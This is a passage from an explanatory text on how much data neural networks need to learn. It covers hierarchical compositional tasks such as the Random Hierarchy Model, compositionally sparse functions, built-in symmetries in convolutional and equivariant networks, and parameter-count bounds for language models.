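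Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that 784-pixel images of handwritten digits have an intrinsic dimension of about 15, and that the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection have an intrinsic dimension of about 50. Their result treats N as fixed, but the number of neurons it uses grows as 2^N, which is about 33,000 for N = 15 and about 10^15 for N = 50. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't by itself make the guarantee practical.

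### Relaxing the assumptions

The assumption about the inputs matters most. The bound for fixed kernels and the leap exponent have versions for independent, unbiased bits. But the lower bound of d^(s/2) doesn't hold for all inputs, as the clustered parity shows. Giving the inputs non-zero averages can also make learning easier, as with the biased bits in sparse parity. The result of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues holds for inputs with a general covariance, but the computing time may be exponential. Montanari and Wang's thresholds and Zhang and colleagues' guarantee both assume independent normal inputs.

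Nearly all the theorems treat the number of hidden directions, r, as a constant, which can obscure how quickly the number of examples needed grows with r. Damian, Lee and Bruna give an example of a function that adds the squares of the components along r − 1 of the directions to the sign of the product of all r components. The learner can use the squares to find the space that contains the first r − 1 directions, but not the individual directions, which it needs to make use of the sign. They conjecture that the number of examples must grow at least as d·e^r, which is linear in d but exponential in r.

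Even after finding all the directions, the learner still has to fit the link function in r dimensions. If the only assumption about the link is that it has one bounded derivative, the curse of dimensionality applies to r instead of d. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data for three directions and about four million times as much for twenty.

Training the layers separately is mainly a convenience for proofs. Zhang and colleagues rely on it to stop the first layer at the right time, and Cornacchia and Massoulié give the first layer only one step. Montanari and Wang keep the second layer fixed, as do Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues. The lower bounds for statistical queries apply to any order of training, as long as the method uses only averages. Evidence about training both layers together includes simulations, such as one by Abbe and colleagues in which the plateaus lasted about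 as long as predicted.

There are fewer results for deeper networks. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) estimate how data needs scale in three-layer networks and in attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. They study Bayesian neural networks, an idealised version of long training with noise. The data needed are roughly proportional to the logarithm of one over the probability that a network with random weights already matches the target, much as in the prior-weighted bound. This probability is usually too hard to calculate, so they compare a few simple patterns that the neurons might form and choose the one with the highest estimated probability. Their estimates reproduce several known growth rates, but they are heuristic and don't show that gradient descent finds the pattern in a reasonable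 time.

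## Learning a hierarchy of parts

Some labels depend on every input but can be computed in a series of steps that each combine only a few items. For example, letters make up words and words make up phrases, and a reader who has recognised a word no longer needs its letters. A learner could learn these steps separately, without handling all the inputs at once. But training examples usually contain only the inputs and the final label, so the learner has to discover the intermediate items itself.

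### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built an artificial task to measure how much data it takes to learn a hierarchy of parts. Their Random Hierarchy Model turns a class label into a string of symbols in L rounds. In each round, every symbol expands into s symbols of the level below. Each symbol has m possible expansions, drawn at random once and then fixed for all examples. The paper calls the expansions of one symbol synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. No two symbols share an expansion, so each string has only one possible label.

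Suppose there are eight classes and eight symbols at each level, with m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. If the label is class 4, the first round replaces it with one of its eight pairs, say (c, f). The second round replaces c and f with one pair each, and the third round turns the resulting four symbols into eight. Generating a string takes one choice of label and seven choices of expansion, each with eight options, so there are 8^8 = 16,777,216 strings. That is also the number of possible eight-symbol strings, so every one of them occurs.

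Someone who knew the rules could read a string from the bottom up. Each pair has one possible parent, so eight symbols reduce to four, then to two and then to the label. The label is therefore a combination of seven small functions, each with two inputs.

This case has none of the structures in the earlier ones. Every string occurs, so the inputs don't lie near a low-dimensional surface. Changing one symbol changes the label about 70% of the time in a typical instance, so the label isn't smooth. The label also depends on all eight inputs.

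There are about 10^52 ways to sort the 64 pairs of one level into eight groups of eight, so there are about 10^157 possible sets of rules for three levels. By the formula for a perfect fit, about 4,200 examples are enough to choose among them with an error of at most 8.75%. A fourth level raises the number of examples only to about 5,500. But searching blindly through so many sets is impossible, so a network needs another way to find the rules.

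### What deep and shallow networks needed

Cagnetta and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of the input. The networks had one more layer than the task has levels and were wide enough that extra width no longer helped. They defined the sample complexity as the size of the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. With eight classes, a random guess is wrong 87.5% of the time, so the threshold is 8.75%.

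For different numbers of classes, synonyms and levels, the sample complexity was close to n_c·m^L, where n_c is the number of classes. It didn't depend on the number of symbols at each level. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results, although their design doesn't specify which symbols belong together.

| Levels | Inputs | Possible strings | Deep network, n_c·m^L | Finite-class formula |
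|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | about 4,200 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 | about 5,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 262,144 | about 6,900 |

The number of inputs is d = s^L, so m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), a fixed power of d. Here the power is 3, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the number of examples needed by eight, while squaring the number of possible strings. The network avoids the curse of dimensionality, but the number of examples it needs still grows much faster than the finite-class formula requires.

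Two-layer networks suffered from the curse. On tasks with two levels, they needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings, even just to reduce their error to 70% of what guessing would give. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where the inner weights barely move, also suffered from it, even when their layers matched the levels of the task. Depth therefore helped only when the network could also learn its features.

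### How counting reveals the synonyms

If a network learns to process strings from the bottom up, its inner layers should stop distinguishing between synonyms. To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every group of symbols at one level with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's output changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated strings. The second layer became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level at about n_c·m^L training examples, which was also when the test error fell. With eight classes and three levels, the network learned the synonyms of all levels at about the same training set size. Each layer from the second upwards was insensitive to swaps at one more level than the layer before it.

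Synonymous pairs also begin to be identifiable from simple counts at roughly n_c·m^L training examples. For a given label, the first pair in the string results from three choices with eight options each, which gives 512 equally likely outcomes. There are 64 possible pairs, so each gets eight outcomes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from eight by about √8, or 35%, so each pair is somewhat more common under some labels than under others. Synonyms have exactly the same frequencies because they share a parent, while other pairs almost always have different ones.

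A learner can estimate these frequencies only from its training examples. With n examples, each combination of a label and a first pair appears n/512 times on average, so its estimated frequency has a relative error of about 1/√(n/512). At n = 4,096 this error is also 35%, and the differences between pairs begin to be detectable. With four levels, each pair has 64 outcomes instead of eight, so the frequencies differ by only about 12.5%, and detecting that takes about 32,768 examples.

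The lowest level is the hardest to learn because it is furthest from the label. Once the network has replaced each pair with its parent, the remaining task has two levels and needs only about 512 examples. This explains why the network learned all levels together.

Cagnetta and colleagues also showed how gradient descent can use the counts. In a simplified two-layer network that sees only the first pair, one gradient step changes the internal value for each possible pair by a weighted sum of its counts under the different labels. With enough data, synonyms therefore get the same value. An algorithm that compares the full lists of counts could need √n_c times fewer examples, about 1,450 instead of 4,096. It is not known whether ordinary training can do as well.

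The strongest evidence that these correlations matter comes from removing them. Cagnetta and colleagues kept the same tree and number of synonyms but chose rules that make every group of symbols equally common under every label, at every level, so the counts contain no information about the label. The error of deep convolutional networks stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The simplest task of this kind, with two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, is parity.

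Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network can learn from these correlations. They train a convolutional network one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns to predict the final label from a single group of s symbols. The prediction can't be accurate, but the best one is a list of label probabilities that is the same for all synonyms. The next layer can therefore use this list as an input in place of the hidden parent symbol.

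Within each layer, a fixed random feature map makes different groups nearly orthogonal, and training fits only the linear weights on these features, which is a convex problem. The network needs m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly, and polynomially many training steps. The proof assumes that groups with different parents have sufficiently different label probabilities, and Ren and colleagues show that suitably random rules usually satisfy this condition. The group size s is also built into the network. The other half of the original claim, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

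### Rare rules and different architectures

In real data, some parts are much more common than others. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) modeled this in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* by giving the k-th most common expansion of each symbol at one level a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)). Detecting an expansion with probability f takes about v·m^(L−1)/f examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level. In the instance with three levels and a = 1, the most common expansion (probability 65%) takes about 780 examples to detect, and the rarest (1%) takes about 50,000. If all expansions were equally common, each would take 4,096.

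With many expansions per symbol, the error falls gradually instead of dropping at one point. After an initial phase of about v·m^(L−1) examples, the error is proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)), where n is the number of training examples. For a = 1, halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. The learning curves of deep convolutional networks matched this prediction.

When the task is instead to predict the last symbol of a string from the others, rare expansions change the lowest loss a model can reach, but not the power of n at which it approaches that loss. This power depends on the hierarchy, because with more data a model can detect correlations between symbols that are further apart. Researchers have since used this idea to predict scaling laws for real text.

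Architecture affects how many examples a network needs to use these correlations. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares convolutional networks with transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In a transformer, every position can draw on every other. The paper's theory predicts that learning the hidden symbols up to level ℓ takes about v·m^(2ℓ+1) examples for a transformer and v·m^(ℓ+2) for a convolutional network. With v = 16 symbols and m = 4 expansions of each, both need about 1,000 examples for the first level. For the third level, a transformer needs about 262,000 and a convolutional network about 16,000. The measured losses fell at the predicted rates.

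The convolutional network has an advantage because both the rules and its filters are the same everywhere in the string. It can learn a rule near the last symbol, where the correlations are strongest, and apply it to distant positions. A third type of network, with local connections but separate filters for each position, matched the convolutional network for the first two drops in loss and then slowed to the transformer's rate.

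This doesn't imply that convolutional networks should be better at language. Their layers exactly matched the tree that generated the strings, whereas the structure of real sentences varies.

### Predicting latents instead of tokens

Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, by predicting tokens, the visible symbols of a string. A few methods instead train a network to predict latents, its own internal representations of hidden parts of the input. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) uses the Random Hierarchy Model to calculate how much data this saves.

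The instance with eight symbols and eight expansions each is unsuitable here because all strings are equally likely, so one part of an unlabelled string provides no information about another. With 16 symbols and eight expansions each, only 128 of the 256 possible pairs occur at each level, and symbols in different parts of a string are correlated.

The path in the tree between a pair of tokens and one token in the neighbouring pair under the same grandparent passes through three rules. Each rule multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the correlation by m, so finding the first level of hidden symbols takes about v·m³ examples, or about 8,200. At the next level, a model that predicts tokens can use the hidden symbols it has found as context, but its target is still at the bottom of the tree. The path therefore gets one rule longer with each level, and the total for L levels is about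 v·m^(L+1) examples. That is about 520,000 for four levels and 34 million for six.

The number of examples needed grows similarly for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that it grew approximately as m^(L+1) in experiments on strings with two levels.

If the model predicts latents, the target moves up the tree as well. Korchinski and colleagues demonstrate this with a clustering algorithm:

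- For each pair, estimate the probabilities of the symbols in the neighbouring pair.
- Sort the pairs into v groups with similar probabilities, since synonyms have the same ones.
- Replace each pair with the label of its group, which halves the length of the string.
- Repeat the process with the group labels as both context and target.

The path always passes through three rules, so every level is as easy to learn as the first. Korchinski and colleagues proved that about v·m³ examples are enough for any number of levels, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every valid group of symbols is reasonably common and that different parents lead to clearly different probabilities. The algorithm finds every hidden level but can't determine which top-level pairs share a class label. That requires on the order of v·m labelled examples, or 128 here.

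They also tested data2vec, an existing method that uses two copies of a transformer. One copy, the student, receives an input with some tokens masked and predicts the internal representations that the other copy, the teacher, forms from the complete input. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. On strings with four levels, the number of examples needed grew as m to the power 2.8, with an uncertainty of about 0.4, which is consistent with 3. Transformers of the same size that predicted masked tokens followed the v·m^(L+1) rule, which gives a power of 5 for four levels.

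Korchinski and colleagues explain this by treating data2vec as repeated clustering. Each time the student learns a level of hidden symbols, the teacher acquires it too, and the next targets include it. The explanation relies on assumptions about what gradient descent learns, although measurements of the student's representations support it. They suggest that predicting tokens may be one reason language models need over 100,000 times as many words as a child. But the evidence comes from artificial strings with a fixed tree. They propose comparing data2vec with next-token prediction at different training set sizes.

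### Functions made of small parts

The Random Hierarchy Model is one example of a much larger class of functions. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it combines a polynomial number of parts, each with at most a small constant number of inputs. The parts don't have to form a regular tree, and several can use the same intermediate result. Tomaso Poggio, a co-author, has long argued that this property explains why deep networks work in high dimensions.

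To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within an error ε, a shallow network may need on the order of (1/ε)^d parameters, while a deep network with the same arrangement of parts as the function needs only about d/ε². For 16 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10^16 parameters for the shallow network and 1,600 for the deep one.

A similar reduction applies to the amount of data. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied regression from noisy examples when the true function is a composition of smooth parts. If each part has t inputs and β bounded derivatives, with β at least 1, sparse deep networks can achieve

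mean squared error ≈ n^(−2β/(2β+t)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is Stone's rate with the number of inputs to each part, t, in place of the total number of inputs, d. For parts with two inputs and one derivative, halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as much data, however many inputs the whole function has. For a general function of 16 inputs with one derivative, it takes about 262,000 times as much.

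When the parts differ, the one with the slowest rate determines the overall rate. A part with many inputs doesn't slow learning if it is smooth enough. For example, adding up 100 numbers takes 100 inputs but has derivatives of every order, so a sum of 100 functions of one input each is still easy to learn. But roughness can accumulate. A part that behaves like a square root near zero magnifies small errors in its input, so the parts that feed into it count as half as smooth.

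Composition doesn't help if an inner part is an arbitrary function of all the inputs. *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors* (Hammond, 2026) considers functions that first reduce d inputs to k numbers by a linear map plus a nonlinear correction. One term in the metric entropy of this class comes from the correction and grows exponentially with d. This term is negligible only when the correction is small.

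Schmidt-Hieber's analysis limits the number of active parameters, but modern networks often have more parameters than examples. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) covers such networks by limiting the size of the weights instead. Its bounds are much weaker than Schmidt-Hieber's. For a binary tree with 16 inputs whose parts have one derivative, the squared error is of order n^(−1/26), which is worse than Stone's n^(−1/9) for a general function of 16 inputs. The new rate is better than Stone's only above about 80 inputs. Huang and colleagues note that their rates may not be the best possible.

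Both results are about the network that fits the data best, or nearly so. They don't show that training can find it.

### Why small parts are not enough

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, each with only a few inputs, can compute it. They take this as a sign that practically all learning problems have this property. But it also means that the property can't distinguish problems that networks learn easily from those they can't learn.

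For example, the parity of 16 bits written as +1 or −1 is their product, so 15 multiplications of two numbers are enough to compute it. These multiplications can form the same binary tree as a Random Hierarchy Model with four levels. Each multiplication is smooth, so a deep network can represent the parity with few parameters, and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem guarantees a good rate for the best-fitting network. But gradient training can't find large parities efficiently.

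Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity makes efficient representation possible but isn't sufficient for efficient learning. They cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which implies that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of a certain polynomial size. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist.

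The Random Hierarchy Model suggests that for a hierarchy to be easy to learn, its parts must also correlate with the label before the learner knows how to combine them. The balanced version of the model has rules of the same form but lacks these correlations. Random rules almost always produce them, while parity requires an exact balance at every level. This makes it plausible that many natural tasks are easy to learn, but it isn't evidence that they are. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that learning to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into their ten classes should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. However, they assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms instead of measuring these numbers.

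A learner also doesn't need correlations if the examples include intermediate results. If each example of a parity lists the running product after every bit, the learner only has to learn how to multiply two signs, and there are four cases. Danhofer and colleagues argue more generally that any efficiently computable function can be learned from separate training sets for its parts. They conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out intermediate steps.

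They regard finding the right parts as the main unsolved problem of optimisation. Researchers do not know which arrangements of parts a learner can discover from inputs and labels alone, or how many intermediate results it needs when those are not enough. There is some evidence that stochastic gradient descent can identify which inputs a function depends on. Researchers do not yet know whether it can also find the parts that combine those inputs without help from the architecture or from a penalty that favours few connections.

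A function can also have many decompositions. For instance, 135,135 different binary trees compute the parity of eight bits, all with parts of the same size. Danhofer and colleagues ask which decomposition a network learns when several would work, and whether this depends on the architecture, the training method or the data.

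## Building a symmetry into the feature map

Some of a problem's structure is obvious before we collect any data. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel moves one place to the right. A designer can build this fact into the feature map so that the learner doesn't have to search through the many functions that violate it.

### Invariance and equivariance

Take an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and suppose that pixels pushed off the right edge re-enter on the left. A function is invariant to shifts if moving the image by one pixel leaves the output unchanged, as with the label "cat". It is equivariant if the output moves with the image. A function that marks the cat's outline, for example, should now mark it one pixel further right. If g is the shift, the conditions are

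f(g·x) = f(x) for invariance, and f(g·x) = g·f(x) for equivariance.

The 1,024 possible shifts form a group: any two combine into a shift in the set, and each can be undone by a shift in the set. If a network applies several equivariant layers and then averages over all positions, its final output is invariant.

A general linear map from this image to another of the same size has a weight for each pair of input and output pixels, 1,048,576 in total. Equivariance forces every output pixel to use the same weights relative to its own position, so only 1,024 remain. A 3 × 3 convolution also assumes locality, so each output pixel depends only on the nearest input pixels, which leaves 9 weights. Suppose each weight takes 8 bits and a fixed rule turns the output image into a yes or no. With ε and δ both 0.05, the finite-class formula for a perfect fit then gives about 116 million examples for the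 general map, 114,000 for the equivariant one and 1,060 for the convolution.

### How much data a symmetry saves

Averaging makes a kernel invariant. The new similarity between x and z is the average of K(x, g·z) over all transformations g in the group, provided that K itself doesn't change when both inputs undergo the same transformation. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, derived the best possible worst-case rate for learning smooth invariant functions from noisy examples. For a finite group with |G| members, it is

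mean squared error ≈ (n·|G|)^(−2s/(2s+d)),

which is Stone's rate with n·|G| in place of n. Each example is worth |G| examples.

Suppose a grower predicts a field's yield from ten soil samples, with one measurement each. The order of the samples doesn't matter, so each field counts as 10! = 3,628,800 examples, one for each order. But the exponent relating error to the amount of data stays the same. Sorting the measurements from smallest to largest confines them to 1/3,628,800 of the ten-dimensional cube, so the learner has far fewer cells to cover. That region still has ten dimensions, however, so halving the width of the cells still multiplies their number by 2^10. If the yield function has one derivative, halving the root-mean-square error takes 4,096 times as much data, with or without the symmetry. The 3.6-million-fold gain in data reduces the error by a factor of about 3.5.

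The gain is smaller for images. Invariance to 1,024 shifts makes each training image worth 1,024, but if we assume only that the target is a function of 1,024 pixels with one derivative, this lowers the root-mean-square error by 0.7%. A shift-invariant function can still vary in almost arbitrary ways with the pixels, so the symmetry alone doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality.

The full factor of |G| is also a limit that small data sets don't quite reach. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give the example of functions on a circle with mirror symmetry, a group of two elements. Up to frequency 3, functions on the circle are combinations of seven waves (counting the constant). Four of these are symmetric, so the symmetry removes less than half of what the learner has to fit. Up to frequency 100, 101 of the 201 waves are symmetric, so the symmetry removes almost exactly half.

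Continuous groups can lower the dimension itself. A water molecule has three atoms and therefore nine coordinates, but its energy doesn't change when the molecule moves or turns. Its position takes three numbers to describe and its orientation takes another three, which leaves three that determine the energy, such as the distances between the atoms. If the energy function has one derivative, halving the root error takes 32 times as much data instead of 2,048 times. In general, Tahmasebi and Jegelka find that the dimension for m atoms falls from 3m to 3m − 6. For thirty atoms it falls from 90 to 84, which reduces the increase in data needed for each halving by a factor of 64, but that increase is still a factor of 2^86.

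### Convolutional and fully connected networks

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest across positions. It can therefore represent the same good predictors, so any difference in how much data the two networks need must involve the training method. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, found such a difference. When a fully connected network starts from normally distributed weights and trains by stochastic gradient descent, it treats all directions in the input space alike, so rotating all training and test inputs together leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. (Such a rotation mixes the values of different pixels rather than turning the picture.) The distribution of the prediction for a new input therefore depends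 on the inputs only through their lengths and the inner products between them.

Suppose every image has 1,024 pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. If a new image's non-zero pixel is in a position where every training image is zero, its inner product with every training image is zero, and a fully connected network can only guess. With fewer than 512 examples this happens at least half the time, so the error is at least 25%. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so what the network learns about one pixel applies to all of them.

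The main result concerns inputs of d independent, normally distributed numbers, labeled by whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Fully connected networks need on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error, while a small convolutional network needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. Because its training treats all rotations of the input alike, the fully connected network must in effect be able to learn every rotated version of the task, and a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles.

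A regression version has explicit constants. The label is a weighted sum of the squared inputs, and the permitted error is 5% of the label's mean square. With 1,024 inputs, a fully connected network needs at least about 499,500 examples, while a suitable convolutional network needs at most 1,024.

The signal is always in the same position in these tasks, whereas a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the signal's position varies. Each input has k patches of d pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, with noise added, and the others contain only noise. The label is the sign of the pattern. The paper also included locally connected networks, which process each patch separately but use different weights for each.

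| Network | What is built in | Order of examples needed | 64 patches of 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Nothing | At least k²d | At least 65,536 |
| Locally connected | Patches | Between kd and k(k + d) | 1,024 to 5,120 |
| Convolutional | Patches and shared weights | At most k + d | At most 80 |

The numbers leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level. Without shared weights, a network has to learn the pattern again in each patch, which raises the number by a factor of about k. Without locality, it also has to learn which pixels belong together, which raises the number by another factor of about k. The lower bounds apply to training methods that, like gradient descent, work the same way however the inputs a network treats alike are rotated.

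Locality can also shorten the search. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) considers labels that depend on a short run of consecutive bits. Gradient descent can learn such labels with a convolutional network, but fails with a fully connected network of polynomial size when the run's length is about the logarithm of the number of bits. With 1,024 bits, there are only 1,015 runs of ten consecutive bits, compared with about 3 × 10^23 sets of any ten bits.

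Slightly stretching or bending a photograph rarely changes what it shows, but convolution doesn't build in invariance to these deformations because they aren't shifts. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks learn to ignore small deformations during training, whereas fully connected networks become more sensitive to them and can perform worse than a fixed kernel. Image networks that were more tolerant of deformations also tended to perform better, although this correlation doesn't prove that tolerance was the cause.

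### Whether built-in symmetry pays when data are plentiful

The main alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the examples. Ordinary networks are often simpler and faster, and with enough data they might learn the symmetry anyway. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, takes this approach.

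*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and translations, using 400,000 simulated scenes of colliding objects. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary one's at every computing budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. According to the fitted curves, the ordinary network would need about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10^18 operations. However, models with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant implementation used the hardware less efficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice.

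With few distinct examples, the ordinary network did far worse than the equivariant one, but augmentation closed the gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

In that study, the error fell at about the same rate for both networks as computation grew. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the rate differed between networks. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The loss fell as a power of data or computation, and a larger exponent means a faster fall.

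| Network | Geometric features | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.14 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6 times |

If these trends continued, the gap would widen indefinitely. Augmentation prevented overfitting when the ordinary network trained repeatedly on 1% of the data, but it didn't raise the compute exponent. Neither did an extra penalty for breaking the symmetry.

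Symmetry alone probably doesn't explain these exponents. Rotations remove only three dimensions from roughly 3m for a molecule with m atoms, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh themselves point out, so the theory of invariant kernels predicts a small change. The four networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms each message takes into account. Finer directional features improved eSEN's compute exponent further, even though eSEN respects the symmetry either way. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from richer geometric features. The ordinary network was also a weak example of its kind, since it got worse with depth, and ordinary transformers were too unstable to include.

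A stronger unconstrained network does much better. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained PET, a transformer that learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. With 730 million parameters, it scored 0.924 on a test of identifying stable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN, and its predictions of crystal vibrations were the best among the five leading open models. A smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets of a molecular benchmark and lower force errors on five. PET made three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same.

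These results show that a model can reach leading accuracy at this scale without built-in rotational symmetry. They compare finished models and don't include scaling exponents, so they don't show whether an equivariant network would improve faster with still more data.

PET is unconstrained only with respect to some symmetries. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies a network would need in order to learn each symmetry of an atom's surroundings to a precision of 0.1 ångströms:

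- Mirror images through a point require two copies.
- Rotations require about 20,000, if the relevant atoms lie within 4 ångströms.
- Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms requires 30!, or about 3 × 10^32.

The figure for rotations includes only the positions of one atom on a sphere. Including turns of the other atoms around that atom's axis would multiply the figure by about 250, to roughly five million, which is still tiny compared with the 30! possible orderings. PET therefore builds in the reordering symmetry, as well as translations, which would otherwise require infinitely many copies. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer also builds in reordering. The dispute is mostly about rotations and reflections, which are practical to learn.

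### When a symmetry is wrong or only approximate

An invariant predictor must give the same answer for an input and all its transformed versions. If the correct answers differ, its best prediction under squared error is their average, and the remaining error is their variance. This is approximation error, so more data can't remove it.

In Brehmer and colleagues' simulations, for example, gravity makes objects fall, so the physics is not the same in every direction. They therefore gave the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. Without that input, a rotation-equivariant network couldn't predict the fall of a motionless ball. Rotating the ball about its centre leaves the input unchanged, so every rotation must also leave the predicted movement unchanged, which is possible only if the network predicts no movement.

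An approximate symmetry can still help when data are scarce. Suppose a grower assumes that four beds of seedlings have the same average height, but the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. Heights within each bed have a variance of 1, and the grower measures n seedlings, split equally among the beds. Using a single average for all four beds gives a mean squared error of 1/n + 0.01, while using separate averages gives 4/n.

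| Seedlings measured | One shared average | Four separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 300 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0004 |

The false assumption halves the error with 100 seedlings but makes it 25 times as large with 10,000. Augmentation may be no safer, because the transformed copies have wrong labels if the symmetry is false. Hammond proves a similar lower limit on error for a different structural assumption. For data near a circle, a predictor that uses a linear feature map with a limited correction always has some error unless the permitted correction grows with the circle's curvature.

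Even a correct symmetry can lead to approximation error if the network implements it with too little computation. Equivariant networks for molecules describe how quantities vary with direction with features of different orders. Order 0 is the same in all directions, order 1 is a vector, and higher orders have finer patterns. In a straightforward implementation, computation grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 4 to 6 takes about 11 times as much. Designers therefore usually stop at a low order and multiply features together to reach higher ones.

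Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested this shortcut on electronic properties of slightly distorted gold crystals, which involve orders up to 6. They fitted an equivariant network called MACE to one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others. The network couldn't fit orders that its products couldn't reach, even on the training structure. It could fit orders that it reached only through products, but on new structures its predictions for them were often no better than predicting zero. Only the orders that it represented directly worked on both the training structure and the new ones.

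PET has no such cutoff, but its symmetry is never exact. Larger versions of the model had smaller symmetry errors in Abbott and colleagues' tests. On an equivariance test in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, usually 1.000, while PET and other unconstrained networks scored close to zero.

Such errors matter most when a calculation depends on perfect symmetry. In one crystal form of titanium, the forces on each atom cancel out, although the structure is unstable. An equivariant network predicts exactly zero force, so a program searching for a lower-energy arrangement leaves the atoms where they are. Small asymmetries in PET's predictions push the atoms towards a more stable form. When Bigi and colleagues ran such searches on 256,963 materials, using the version of PET that conserves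 energy, 70% of the structures kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångströms and 88% to within 0.1. Averaging the predictions over many rotations reduces the asymmetry but requires running the network once for each rotation.

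## Large neural networks and language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. English text has no known rules as exact as the symmetries of a molecule, so a language model starts with weaker assumptions than an equivariant network and has to learn most of its features from data.

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 8.9 × 10^10, so the finite-class formula for a perfect fit requires about 1.8 trillion independent examples for an error of 0.05. No model can fit text perfectly, because most sentences can continue in more than one way, so the formula for an imperfect fit applies, and it requires about 18 trillion examples.

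Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, an open model released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That would meet the formula's requirement if the tokens were independent examples, but tokens in the same document depend on one another. Counting documents instead, at 1,000 tokens each, gives 36 billion examples, about 1/500 of the number required. The formula also bounds the share of wrong answers, whereas the usual loss for a language model is ln(1/p), which has no upper limit, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

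A common rule for making the best use of a computing budget is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For this model that is 160 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of 18 trillion. Models trained at this ratio still predict new text about as well as their training text.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

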